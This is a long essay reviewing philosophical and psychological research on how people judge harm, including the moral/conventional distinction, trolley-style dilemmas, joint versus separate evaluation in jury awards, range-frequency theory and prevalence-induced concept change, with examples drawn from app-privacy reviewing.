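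So holism alone doesn't establish Dancy's particularism. It is still unclear whether the list of exceptions is short enough to write down, which matters to anyone who wants to replace judgement with a checklist. But even a generalist who thinks that every harm counts against an act can't conclude from "this harms him" that the act is wrong without knowing whether he deserved the harm, agreed to it, or suffered it in fair competition.

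### What a bare claim of harm leaves open

"The doctor harmed her" is incomplete unless it is clear what her outcome is being compared with, much as "the village is forty kilometres away" is incomplete unless it is clear where the distance is measured from. Once someone names the baseline, there is one right answer, so harm is not a matter of opinion. If a patient would have been worse off without treatment, for example, it is false that the treatment harmed her compared with no treatment. Two people who disagree about whether she was harmed may both be right if they are using different baselines. If they are using the same one, at least one of them is mistaken about the facts or about how much the outcomes matter to her.

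Some baselines are also better than others, because people ask about harm for a purpose. The lawyer's figure of five deaths is useful only for his own purpose. A patient suing for negligence wants to know what a competent doctor would have done. A health ministry deciding whether to pay for the treatment wants to know what happens to people who don't get it, and what else the money would buy.

A company whose phone feature shows a violent man where his former partner is might point out that he could have hidden a tracker in her car instead. Alice could give the same kind of excuse for stealing the golf clubs, that Eve would have taken them anyway, and it is no better here. The company might instead compare the feature with a phone that can't share its location at all, but then it would have to count the hikers and skiers the feature has helped as well as the women it has endangered. For designers,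 a version that stops sharing after a day is a more useful baseline than either, because they can still build it.

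## Experiments that add, remove or change the facts of a case

Philosophers test a theory of harm by changing one detail of a story, such as whether a waiter can expect a tip, and checking whether their verdict changes. Psychologists do the same with hundreds of people, adding, removing or altering one circumstance and comparing the answers. Few of them set out to test whether those answers are mistaken.

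### Turiel's two kinds of rule

The most influential claim in this field is that some circumstances make no difference to whether people judge a harmful act wrong. From the mid-1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his followers argued that people separate *moral* rules from *conventional* ones. A rule against hitting people is moral. Breaking it hurts somebody, and people regard that as serious and as wrong in every country and century, even if a teacher or government allows it. A rule against talking in class without being called on is conventional. It helps lessons run smoothly, but another school may not have it, and the teacher can drop it.

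To find out whether people think this way, researchers describe someone breaking a rule, then ask how bad the act was and why, whether it would be wrong elsewhere, and whether it would be all right if the teacher said the school had no such rule. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) summarises some 25 years of results. Children as young as three and a half, and adults of many nationalities and religions, gave the answers Turiel expected, but psychopaths did not. If those answers hold for harm in general, people ignore when and where a harmful act happened and whether anyone permitted it.

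Other psychologists had already found that some people treat apparently harmless acts as moral offences. Poorer participants in Brazil and the United States strongly condemned cleaning a toilet with the national flag in private. But nobody had shown that a harmful act could fail to produce the moral pattern. Kelly and colleagues noticed that all the harmful acts in these studies came from the schoolyard, such as pulling hair or pushing somebody off a swing, even when one researcher tested murderers in prison.

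So they wrote nine sets of cases, most of them about adults, and put them online as the "Four Minute Morality Survey", which drew 1,635 unpaid volunteers. Each person read one case, said whether the act was OK, and rated it from 0 ("not at all bad") to 9 ("very bad"). A second screen then showed a changed version of the case with the same two questions. The set each person got and the order of the two versions were chosen at random.

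In one version of a set of scenarios, an officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago gives a sailor who was drunk on watch five lashes, at a time when whipping is legal and almost everyone approves of it. In the other version, an officer does the same on an American ship in 2004. Six other sets changed whether the act was permitted. In one, a sergeant who trains commandos threatens and physically abuses them in mock interrogations, which often leave injuries that last a week or more. In one version the Pentagon has banned the practice, and in the other it never has and his superiors accept it.

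| The act | What differed between the versions | "OK" in the first version | "OK" in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in training | Allowed / forbidden | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting someone at school | Allowed / forbidden | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | Allowed / forbidden | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | Allowed / forbidden | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | Allowed / forbidden | 15% | 1% |
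| Pulling hair at school | Allowed / forbidden | 14% | 4% |
| Whipping a sailor | 300 years ago / in 2004 | about 50% | about 10% |
| Keeping slaves | Ancient Greece and Rome / the American South | 11% | 7% |
| Eating parts of dead relatives at a funeral | In a foreign culture / in Northern California | 74% | 56% |

The funeral case tested the philosopher Shaun Nichols's proposal that strong negative feelings make people apply a rule everywhere. Kelly and colleagues assumed that most of their volunteers would find the ritual upsetting, yet many judged it acceptable abroad but not in California.

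The order of the two screens also significantly affected the answers in all but three of the scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues say it isn't clear how to interpret this. Their percentages average over the two orders. Gaps as wide as 58% against 9% are unlikely to come from the order alone, but the four-point gap for slavery might. The slavery cases were also very short, so participants had to imagine whatever they left out. They described the Greek and Roman slaves as rowing, fighting, farming and keeping house, and the American slaves as farming and keeping house.

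A more basic limit of the survey is that participants judged whether an act was OK and how bad the behaviour was, but not how much it hurt anyone. A participant may think that five lashes hurt as much in 1704 as in 2004, but that an officer surrounded by people who approve of whipping is less to blame. Permission can also change other facts of the case. A commando who signs up knowing about the mock interrogations has arguably agreed to them, whereas one whose sergeant defies a ban has not. So the percentages show that judgements differed greatly, but not that anyone made an error. To fail the contradiction test, a participant would have to believe that permission cannot matter and then let it affect their judgement, and the survey didn't measure that belief.

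### The dispute over permission

In *The morality of harm*, Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) repeated part of the survey and took account of people's reasons for their answers. They concluded that harm alone doesn't produce Turiel's pattern, and that people treat a harmful act as wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say, when they also see it as unjust or as a violation of somebody's rights. They also objected that the original percentages described whole groups, so readers couldn't tell how many individuals had changed their answer.

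Stich, Fessler and Kelly, in *On the Morality of Harm*, reply to the complaint by working out how many participants must have judged the two cases differently. About 90% rejected whipping in the case set in 2004, and about 50% accepted it in the case set 300 years ago. Even if all of the roughly 10% who accepted it in the 2004 case also accepted it in the earlier one, at least 40% of participants must have changed their judgement. Counting individual participants gives 41%.

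In the repeat study, however, only 16% switched on that case. When the researchers changed whether whipping was permitted, rather than changing the date, 3% switched, compared with 17.5% in the original. The results for the commandos were identical in the two studies. Stich and colleagues suggest that the differences might be due to the smaller samples, which were a fifth to a sixth the size of the original ones. That would leave a few dozen people for each case, so the estimates are rough. But a gap of 25 points is large even for groups that small, and thinking about their reasons may have made some people more consistent.

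Their main objection is that there are two sorts of rights. Some depend on local law. When they wrote, a 15-year-old who passed the test had the right to a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India, and New Zealand's parliament could have raised the age whenever it liked. Many people also believe in rights that everyone has and no government can remove. Suppose Tom condemns an act because he thinks it violates a right of this second sort. If he then says that no authority could make the act OK, that follows logically from his belief. He would reason the same way about a harmless act that violated such a right, so his answer may have nothing to do with harm. Sousa and Piazza (2014) later wrote of "basic" rights, which suggests that they do mean the second sort.

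Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, raises a different objection. In four of the nine sets, the victim has done something wrong and the harm is his punishment. A person can consistently believe that nobody may ever hurt an innocent person and that the proper authorities decide whether to allow corporal punishment.

That leaves hitting at school, which 52% accepted once the teacher had allowed it, even though the victim was innocent. Rosas thinks the question mixed the school's rule with the moral one, like asking whether a boy may steal flowers when his father has told him to. "It's OK" may mean only that the child didn't break a rule of that school. Rosas would ask separately whether the act broke the school's rule and whether it was morally wrong. As evidence that the wording matters, he cites interviews in which Larry Nucci and Turiel asked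 religious young people whether it would be wrong for religious authorities to remove a rule. More than 90% of the Catholics said it would be wrong to remove rules against stealing or hurting others, but only 40% said it would be wrong for the Pope to change rules about religious or sexual behaviour.

Rosas's account of the hitting case is plausible, but he did not test it experimentally, and he concedes that the answers about slavery may count against Turiel. The survey does at least rule out the claim that people condemn every harmful act in the same way, regardless of where it happens or who allows it.

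### Facts that readers supply for themselves

Two people who seem to disagree about a harm may have pictured different facts. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) studied whether people think a moral disagreement about a harmful act has a single right answer, even when one side is a complete outsider. They suspected that participants in earlier studies had made assumptions about how the outsider understood the act. When they redesigned the questions to address those assumptions, participants were much more inclined to say there was one right answer.

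*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) opens with the example "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" isn't a word, but people who read the sentence judge that the man did something immoral. They infer this from the sentence's structure, in which somebody acts on purpose and somebody weaker suffers.

Schein and Gray build a theory of moral judgement on this. They hold that people condemn an act more strongly the more it seems to involve an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim, breaks a norm and arouses bad feeling. They use "harm" only for the combination of intentional agent, damage and vulnerable victim. An earthquake sets back people's interests, but it isn't a harm in their sense because nobody intended it. They also mean harm as people perceive it. One turkey farmer may see nothing wrong in small cages and seared beaks, while another,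 who believes his birds have rich mental lives, would never treat them that way.

According to the theory, perceiving harm in an act leads people to judge it wrong, and judging an act wrong also leads them to perceive harm in it. The second effect matters most for spotting mistakes, because a person who already disapproves of something may start to see victims who aren't there. Schein and Gray mention John Harvey Kellogg's health guide, which in 1890 quoted a claim that masturbation had been more disastrous for humanity than plague, war or smallpox. That claim is about outcomes, and it fails the forecast test. But people who perceive harm after disapproving of an act aren't always wrong about the harm.

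The same theory bears on a well-known puzzle. In a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once on holiday. They use contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Many people condemn them, and still do when they struggle to give a reason. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that people make such judgements from feeling and look for reasons afterwards.

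Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, asked participants whether they believed the story, and they tended not to. Although they were told that no harm had come of it, they thought harm was likely, which is an ordinary reason to disapprove. They were therefore judging a different case from the one the researchers had in mind. In real life, it is sensible to expect one night of incest to damage a family. A participant who refuses to set that expectation aside has not followed the instructions, but he hasn't misjudged how such things usually turn out.

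Haidt's supporters can answer that the doubts about harm are excuses people invent afterwards. Schein and Gray reply that people connect these acts with harm even when researchers measure their quick reactions, before they have had time to think of excuses. But quick reactions can't show whether the sense of harm or the sense of wrong came first. Ratings of harm and wrongness often rise and fall together, but in the theory, each causes the other, so this would happen whichever had the stronger effect. It would also happen if some participants used "harmful" to mean "wrong".

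McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, doubt that moral judgement has a single core such as harm. On their account, people learn to sort acts into right and wrong through practice, much as a frequent traveller learns what belongs in a suitcase. People condemn taboo acts quickly and rarely discuss them, so they get little practice in explaining why the acts are wrong. That would produce dumbfounding even if people held no hidden belief about harm.

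They also describe an experiment that may help to explain context neglect. Participants read either that somebody used a basketball when a boat sank, or that a basketball was well worn, and then had to confirm that basketballs float. Those who had read about the boat were faster. Everybody knew that basketballs float, but the sentence about the boat brought the fact to mind. By the same logic, a reviewer may know that some people's partners are violent, but not think of it while reading about a feature for finding friends at a festival.

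### Who the victim is

Readers of a case often have to assume how easily somebody can be hurt. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues asked Americans to what extent various targets were "especially vulnerable" to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. Liberals tended to give higher ratings than conservatives to the environment and to groups such as undocumented immigrants, and conservatives tended to give higher ratings to police officers, corporate leaders, God and the Bible. Committed liberals also distinguished sharply between very vulnerable and hardly vulnerable targets, while conservatives rated the targets more alike. The published version, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, reports twelve studies in which these assumptions also predicted moral judgements and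 charitable choices.

To test whether the assumptions cause the judgements, the researchers gave 506 people a story about Nicole French, who runs an investment bank. As she walks to her car late one evening, a homeless man named James Smith asks her for money. She has plenty but hurries past. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group went straight to the questions, a second first wrote a few sentences about how French could be vulnerable to harm, and the third did the same for Smith.

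People who had written about French's vulnerability judged her more leniently. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the wrongness of her behaviour at 3.85 on average, against 4.34 in the group that wrote nothing. Writing about Smith made no real difference (4.38). The researchers think this is because people already see the homeless as highly vulnerable, so they learned nothing new from the exercise.

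Participants thought of the extra facts themselves rather than being given them, perhaps that a woman alone by a garage at dusk might be frightened. If those who wrote nothing would agree that this is relevant, they may have judged more harshly because they overlooked it, but the researchers didn't ask them. The writing task may also have caused some of the leniency, since people who have just spent several minutes sympathising with one side can give it too much weight. The experiment therefore shows that shifting attention can move a judgement by about half a point, but not which judgement was better.

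The political differences don't reveal mistakes either. How often police officers or immigrants are harmed is partly a matter of fact, so researchers could use crime and injury figures to apply the forecast test to some of these assumptions. The figures couldn't settle whether the Bible can be a victim. Womick and colleagues deliberately don't address whether the assumptions are true.

In *The Moral Psychology of Raceless, Genderless Strangers*, Hester and Gray criticise experiments that don't specify the characters' race, gender, age, religion or group membership. An experimenter who calls the characters "a stranger" and "a workman" leaves these facts out, though readers may still imagine them. Hester and Gray also criticise experiments that ignore the identity of the person judging.

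Experiments that restore omitted facts have found mixed effects. *Moral Chivalry* (2016), a study led by the neuroscientist Oriel FeldmanHall, found that when participants had to choose between pushing a man or a woman in front of a runaway trolley, the great majority said they would push the man. In a different task, participants also gave up more to help women than to help men. Most trolley problems omit the victim's gender, but it clearly affected these choices. The effect is an error only for participants who would say, on reflection, that a victim's gender shouldn't matter, and some people sincerely think it should.

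By contrast, *Virtuous victims* reports that people see the victim of a wrong as more moral than the same person in a neutral version of the story. In one experiment, 904 participants saw a photograph of the person, who was black or white, male or female, and in some versions the victim of an iPad theft. Participants rated victims 0.44 points higher for morality, and neither race nor gender changed that difference by a statistically significant amount. But the estimate for race is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a boost for black victims anywhere from a quarter of a point smaller to half a point larger than the boost for white victims. Hester and Gray are right that identity can matter, but that doesn't mean every finding about anonymous characters would change if participants saw their faces.

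### A dilemma with and without its story

These experiments mostly add or replace facts in a case, but *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* reports an attempt to remove nearly all of the story. In late 2022, Carron and colleagues gave 334 first-year psychology students in Montpellier three dilemmas in which killing one stranger would save five people. In one, the student stands on a footbridge and can push a large man onto the tracks to stop a runaway trolley.

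Half of the students read the story and were then asked how appropriate it would be to push the man and whether they would do it. The other half got only the questions, which still mentioned the stranger, the bridge, the trolley and the five workmen. The main things these students weren't told were that pushing the man was the only way to save the five and that it would work.

The story made the students more willing to carry out the sacrifice, by half a point on a six-point scale, but didn't change their views of how appropriate it was. Among students who read it, 32% were more willing to push than their own judgement of the act would suggest, compared with 8% of those who hadn't read it. Most students still leaned against pushing.

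Carron and colleagues suggest that the assurances made the sacrifice seem more likely to succeed, and the students who read the story did rate it as somewhat more plausible. But that rise accounts for only about a sixth of the effect on willingness. Like the people who read about Julie and Mark, the students also doubted what they were told. Across both groups, they rated the plausibility that no better option existed at an average of only 2.6 out of 6.

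It makes sense to be less willing to kill a man when you haven't been told that his death will save anyone, so the students without the story weren't making a mistake. The missing-fact test doesn't apply either, because nobody later gave those students the assurances and asked whether they had changed their minds. The steady answers about appropriateness may mean that people judge the act by a rule against killing, which the assurances don't affect. Every student judged the act before saying what they would do, so the first answer may have influenced the second. The sample was also young and 86% female.

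### What people say and what they do

The students in Carron and colleagues' study only said what they would do. To compare what people say with what they do, researchers have to give them a real choice, or one they believe is real. This makes the forecast test possible, because an answer to "would you do it?" is a prediction that can be checked against the choice.

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave participants a series of choices between keeping money, up to £20 in all, and giving some of it up to spare another volunteer painful electric shocks. The other volunteer was in fact working with the researchers. People who only read about such a choice expected to be much kinder than the participants who faced it were. The gap narrowed when the written version gave more detail, including what they stood to gain.

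This is one of the few results in this area that shows an actual error, since the readers' prediction was wrong partly because the description was thin. But they misjudged their own selfishness. Someone can know exactly how much a shock hurts, call it a serious harm, and still underestimate how tempting the money will be. So the experiment is only weak evidence that thin descriptions make people misjudge harm, though it is much better evidence that people given such descriptions misjudge themselves as a result.

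Participants may also have assumed that nobody would be badly injured, which was reasonable because a scientist had set up the equipment and approved the shocks. Kelly and colleagues' survey suggests how much that kind of permission can matter. If the scientist's approval made participants less worried about the other person, some of the gap came from a difference in the facts as they understood them.

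Another experiment found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) took students at a Belgian university into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five a very painful but not lethal shock. Each student could press a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked, but the students didn't know that. Of the students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only read about the same choice said they would.

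The students had earlier answered a set of trolley-style dilemmas about people. Their answers didn't predict who would press the button in front of real mice, but they helped predict how uncomfortable and doubtful students felt about the decision. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

The gap between 84% and 66% is a failed forecast about the same choice, so it passes the test for error, at least for the group as a whole. Like the money experiment, it concerns what people will do, and neither group gave a wrong estimate of how much a shock hurts a mouse. The failure of the trolley answers to predict the real choice is harder to interpret. Somebody could refuse to kill a man to save five others, yet shock a mouse to spare five other mice, without any inconsistency. And when 84% of people make the same choice, there isn't much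 variation left for a questionnaire to predict.

Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene, in a 2019 commentary, objected that Bostyn and colleagues had overlooked evidence in favour of the dilemmas and misunderstood what the dilemmas do best, which is reveal how people think. That is a fair defence of using trolley problems to find out, for example, whether pushing a man feels worse than pulling a lever. But anyone who wants to predict what people will do would do better to describe the real situation as fully as possible, and then check the answers against what some people actually do.

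## Experiments that change what a case is compared with

Even when a case is fully described, readers have to compare it with something to judge whether the harm is large or small. The philosophers' baselines are ways the same person's life could have gone, but readers also compare a case with other people's cases that they have just read or can easily remember. In most of the experiments below, researchers keep the facts of a case the same and change the cases around it, so any change in judgement must come from those other cases.

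### Judging things alone or side by side

The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee (1996) described two second-hand music dictionaries, both published in 1993. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary were willing to pay about $24 for the small one and $20 for the big one. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the big one.

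Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everybody knows that a torn cover is bad. According to this *evaluability hypothesis*, people who judge something on its own rely on the attributes that are easy to judge, even if others matter more. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies in which preferences changed between separate and joint evaluation, and argued that this single hypothesis explains the changes.

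Harms have hard-to-judge attributes too. Suppose two apps record where people go. One keeps the records for ninety days and has a well-written notice saying so. The other keeps them for three days, and its notice is full of spelling mistakes. A reviewer who sees only one app may not know whether ninety days is long, but she can spot bad spelling. She might therefore worry more if she saw the second app than if she saw the first, although a violent partner could learn far more from the first app's records. If she saw both, she would notice that the first app keeps records much longer.

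Judging options separately can produce a clear mistake. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes thought better of a set with 24 intact pieces than of a set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, plus some broken ones. The second set can't be worse, because the owner could throw the broken pieces away. The preference reversed when people saw both sets. If people judge harms in the same way, a report of five broken legs might seem worse than one of the same five broken legs and ten bruises, because the bruises make the typical injury milder.

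### Penalties for injury and fraud

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) tested whether legal penalties also depend on what people compare a case with. They recruited 1,035 jury-eligible people in Travis County, Texas. Each read a summary of a lawsuit against a large company that already had to pay the victim $500,000 in compensation, then decided how much more the company should pay as punishment.

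Some cases involved physical harm, such as a child who needed a hospital stay after a childproof safety cap failed, or a patient injured by a surgeon who ignored standard safety rules. Others involved financial harm, such as a company selling repainted cars as new to a leasing agency. After judging one case alone, each participant read a case of the other kind, said whether the second defendant deserved more, less or the same punishment, and then set that defendant's penalty.

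The median award for a physical injury, averaged over the three injury cases, was $1 million when participants judged the injury first and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. The median rose in all three injury cases, while the awards for financial harm didn't change significantly. A third of the participants rated the punishment from 0 to 8 instead of naming a sum, and their ratings followed the same pattern, so the shift wasn't just due to confusion about money.

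Sunstein and colleagues explain this by the way people use words like "large". Most people will agree that an eagle is large and a cabin is small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Similarly, somebody who reads about a boy whose pyjamas caught fire will call his burns severe by comparing them with other household accidents, without thinking of lost savings or dying dolphins. People who judge a fraud alone compare it with other frauds, so they may punish a bad fraud about as heavily as a bad injury, even if they think that injuries are generally worse. Changing the comparison causes no trouble with words like "large", but dollars are supposed to measure different kinds of cases on the same scale, as centimetres do for eagles and cabins.

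The experiment measured how much people wanted to punish, which depends on more than the harm. In earlier research, the same group had found that a simple formula predicted the awards in 28 cases quite accurately:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the conduct × severity of the harm × translation factor

The translation factor, the rate at which someone turns a wish to punish into money, varies widely. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) describes how groups that agree on a rating of four out of six for a company's misconduct might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. The financial cases could have raised the awards for injury by making the injuries, the conduct or both look worse.

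Sunstein and colleagues use the term "judgment reversal" both when seeing two cases together changes which one people punish more and when it only makes them want to adjust the penalties. They expect the order to change most often when the victims' compensation differs. Juries tend to use the compensation as a starting point for the punishment, so a fraud with $10 million in compensation may attract a larger penalty than an injury with $500,000 when each is judged alone. People who saw both would probably punish the injury more. The researchers had only preliminary evidence for this when they wrote.

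### The dispute over which mode is better

The two groups that judged a failed safety cap read the same facts about it but gave very different awards. Under the contradiction test, at least one of the awards is wrong if the participants would agree that a dishonest car dealer is irrelevant to what the cap's manufacturer deserves. Sunstein and colleagues favour the higher award. They think most people would usually be more confident in judgements made with a wider view, and that comparing the cases reminds people that a child's injury is a different kind of loss from a leasing agency's. Participants would probably accept that reminder as relevant.

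The wider view has problems too. The researchers admit that a lawyer who knew about these results could easily choose a comparison that raised or lowered an award. The defence lawyer in Sinnott-Armstrong's example does this when he points out that his client could have killed five people. Because of this risk, the researchers reject showing juries cases of other kinds and suggest giving judges more power to correct extreme awards. The experiment also compared each injury with only one other case. If participants had seen the safety cap beside a deliberate poisoning, the award might have fallen.

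*Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2002) responds to replies from other legal scholars. Mark Kelman had argued that people may sometimes judge better because they stay within one category. A parent deciding how to respond to a child's misbehaviour, for example, doesn't obviously need to think about fraud. Sunstein and colleagues agreed that narrow judgements aren't always inferior, and that consistency is only one of the things a legal system should care about.

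Cary Coglianese pointed out that a comparison can mislead by leaving out facts. Suppose one federal law fines people $20,000 for injuring birds and another fines employers $10,000 for dangerous working conditions. The fines look absurd side by side. But employers might also face heavy penalties under state law, and the government might enforce the workplace rule much more often. Sunstein and colleagues accepted the point but doubted that lawmakers had considered such facts when they set the fines. Joint evaluation can therefore also cause context neglect, because the contrast between two numbers distracts people from the circumstances behind them.

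Theodore Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells looked at real verdicts. They reasoned that if the experiment was right, judges should punish physical injury relatively more heavily than juries do, because judges see many kinds of case and a jury sees only one. They found that juries awarded about the same ratio of punitive to compensatory damages whether or not somebody had been physically injured, while judges awarded a much higher ratio when somebody had. This suggests that the effect is not confined to written summaries. But nobody assigned the lawsuits to judges and juries at random, so the cases may have differed in other ways. Sunstein and colleagues also know of no direct evidence that judges compare different kinds of case unless someone asks them to.

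Eisenberg and his co-authors still thought the legal system worked fairly well, because the compensation in a case is a good predictor of the punishment. Sunstein and colleagues replied that awards can be predictable without making sense. If compensation is usually higher for fraud than for injury, punishment will predictably be higher for fraud too, regardless of which is worse.

In a later article, *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) writes that the experiments don't settle whether either way of judging is reliable. The dishes experiment shows that separate evaluation can be plainly wrong, but joint evaluation can exaggerate differences that hardly matter. A reviewer who compares an app that keeps location records for 90 days with one that keeps them for 95 may prefer the first, although the shorter period makes no user safer. Which mode is better depends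 on whether the comparison draws attention to something that matters to the people affected.

### A formula for the comparison set

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed *range-frequency theory*, which makes it possible to calculate how the other cases will affect a judgement. Its formula is:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is how severe a case seems, from 0 to 1. R, the *range* score, is the case's position between the mildest and the worst case in the set:

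R = (this case − mildest case) / (worst case − mildest case)

F, the *frequency* score, is the share of the other cases that are milder than this one. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the range matters compared with frequency.

Suppose an act has a severity of 5, and w is 0.5. If the other acts have severities of 1, 2, 3 and 9, then R is (5 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.5. Three of the four other acts are milder, so F is 0.75, and J is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. If the other acts have severities of 1, 7, 8 and 9, R is still 0.5, but only one of the four is milder, so F falls to 0.25 and J to 0.375.

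| Severities of all the acts judged | R for the act of severity 5 | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 17 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The act does the same harm in every row, but it seems worst among mostly mild acts and mildest among mostly severe ones. In the last row, the worst act has a severity of 17 instead of 9, which makes every other act look milder even though the order is the same as in the second row.

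Real judges may weight the range and the order differently, and the theory doesn't specify which past cases they will have in mind. It describes only how severe an act *seems*. After a week of reading about kidnappings, a reviewer can feel that a stolen password is trivial and still know that it could ruin somebody. But if she has to label each act "harmful" or "not harmful", and her cutoff is a perceived severity of about 0.6, she will flag the act in the second row and pass it in the other three.

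Psychologists have long known that judging one crime can affect how people judge the next. In 1976, Albert Pepitone and Mark DiNubile published a study of *contrast effects* in how severe people think crimes are and how they would punish them. In a contrast effect, an assault seems milder to somebody who has just judged a murder than to somebody who has just judged another assault. Most people would consider this a mistake, because an assault doesn't deserve a shorter sentence just because the judge sentenced a murderer that morning.

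### When bad cases become rare

The formula predicts that if severe cases gradually disappear, the remaining cases will seem worse. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested this in seven experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They began with coloured dots because a dot's exact blueness is easy to control.

In Study 1, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second, and decided whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For half the students, dots from the blue half of the range came up about 50% of the time throughout. For the others, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 trials, then fell in steps to 6% by trial 351 and stayed there. Students who saw the same mixture throughout judged the dots the same way at the end as at the beginning. Students who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call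 dots blue that they would have called purple earlier.

The next four experiments tested how robust this was, again with dots:

- Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and the effect still appeared.
- They told some participants to judge each dot the same way if they saw it again, and promised some of these a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. Neither measure removed the effect.
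- They reduced the number of blue dots suddenly instead of gradually, which made no significant difference.
- They made blue dots more common instead of rarer, and participants became less willing to call a dot blue.

The results with the bonus are a little more encouraging than the summary suggests. The researchers estimated that the shift was about 30% smaller among people who could win the bonus than among people given no special instructions, so trying harder may help somewhat. Among people who were told to be consistent but offered no bonus, the shift was about 27% larger than among those given no special instructions.

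In Study 6, computer-generated faces replaced the dots. As threatening faces became rarer, about 24 students in the changing condition began to call fairly neutral faces threatening.

Study 7 is the most relevant to harm. Levari and colleagues wrote 381 short proposals for experiments on human volunteers, and asked several hundred Americans to rate whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out, from 1 ("definitely not") to 7 ("definitely"). They used the average ratings to choose 273 proposals, which they classed as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. In one ethical proposal, participants would list the cities they would most like to visit. In an ambiguous one, they would receive a plant that was supposed to relieve itching but actually caused it. In an unethical one, they would have to lick a frozen piece of human faeces.

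Levari and colleagues then asked 84 Harvard students to imagine that they sat on a review board, and to approve or reject 240 proposals. For half of the students, ethical, ambiguous and unethical proposals each made up a third of the total throughout. For the others, the share of unethical proposals was a third until trial 96, then fell to 25%, 17% and 8%, and was about 4% from trial 169 onwards. Between the first 48 decisions and the last 48, students who saw unethical proposals become rare grew more likely to reject ambiguous ones, while students who saw a steady mixture did not.

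Those students were judging by a different standard at the end than at the start, and they probably wouldn't have defended the change. An itch is just as bad for a volunteer whether or not other researchers are proposing something disgusting. But the experiment doesn't show that the later standard was too strict. Levari and colleagues say there is no objectively correct answer about whether a proposal is acceptable. The students may have been too lenient at first, because the itching plant looked harmless next to the faeces. A reviewer could have a good reason to become stricter as the worst cases disappear, if she now has time to deal with smaller ones. That reason didn't apply here, because the students could reject as many proposals as they liked from the start.

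The paper's abstract says that the effect occurred even when researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist, but Levari and colleagues tested warnings and payments only with the dots, not with the proposals. A review board might respond differently, because it can write a rule such as "reject any study that causes pain or itching without the volunteer's agreement" and check its later decisions against it, whereas nobody can write down exactly where purple ends and blue begins. The experiment with an increasing share also used dots, so it didn't test whether making unethical proposals more common makes reviewers more lenient. Pepitone and DiNubile's work on crimes suggests that it might.

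The researchers extend this finding to organisations that try to reduce social problems. People who make a problem rarer may start counting milder cases and conclude that they have made no progress. This matters for forecasts and trends because a count of "harmful incidents" can stay level while the incidents become much less serious.

### Who shows the effect, and when

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* compared older and younger adults' judgements of colours and ethics, and found that the older adults were less sensitive to changes in how common a category was. A computer model of the answers suggested that this was partly because older adults repeated their previous responses, so their steadier judgements were not necessarily better or based on a fixed standard.

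An attempt to repeat a related finding was less successful. Devine and colleagues (2022) showed 419 young women pictures of female bodies and found that, as thin bodies became more common, the women were more likely to call in-between bodies overweight. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, which runs a project to repeat published psychology experiments, tried the same procedure with 201 women, who each judged 800 images. The main effect was in the same direction but about a seventh of the original size, and it was not statistically significant.

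Clearer Thinking doesn't treat this as strong evidence against the effect. The original researchers had expected the most ambiguous bodies to be those with a body mass index near 20, but judgements changed most for bodies between about 23 and 32. The procedure counted nearly all of those as overweight, so women in the group that saw more and more thin bodies hardly ever saw them. That made the experiment much less sensitive than planned, and a sample of 201 was probably too small. Because the experiment was about bodies, it is also little evidence of whether the result for research proposals would replicate. The study of older adults is more useful for that, because it included ethical judgements.

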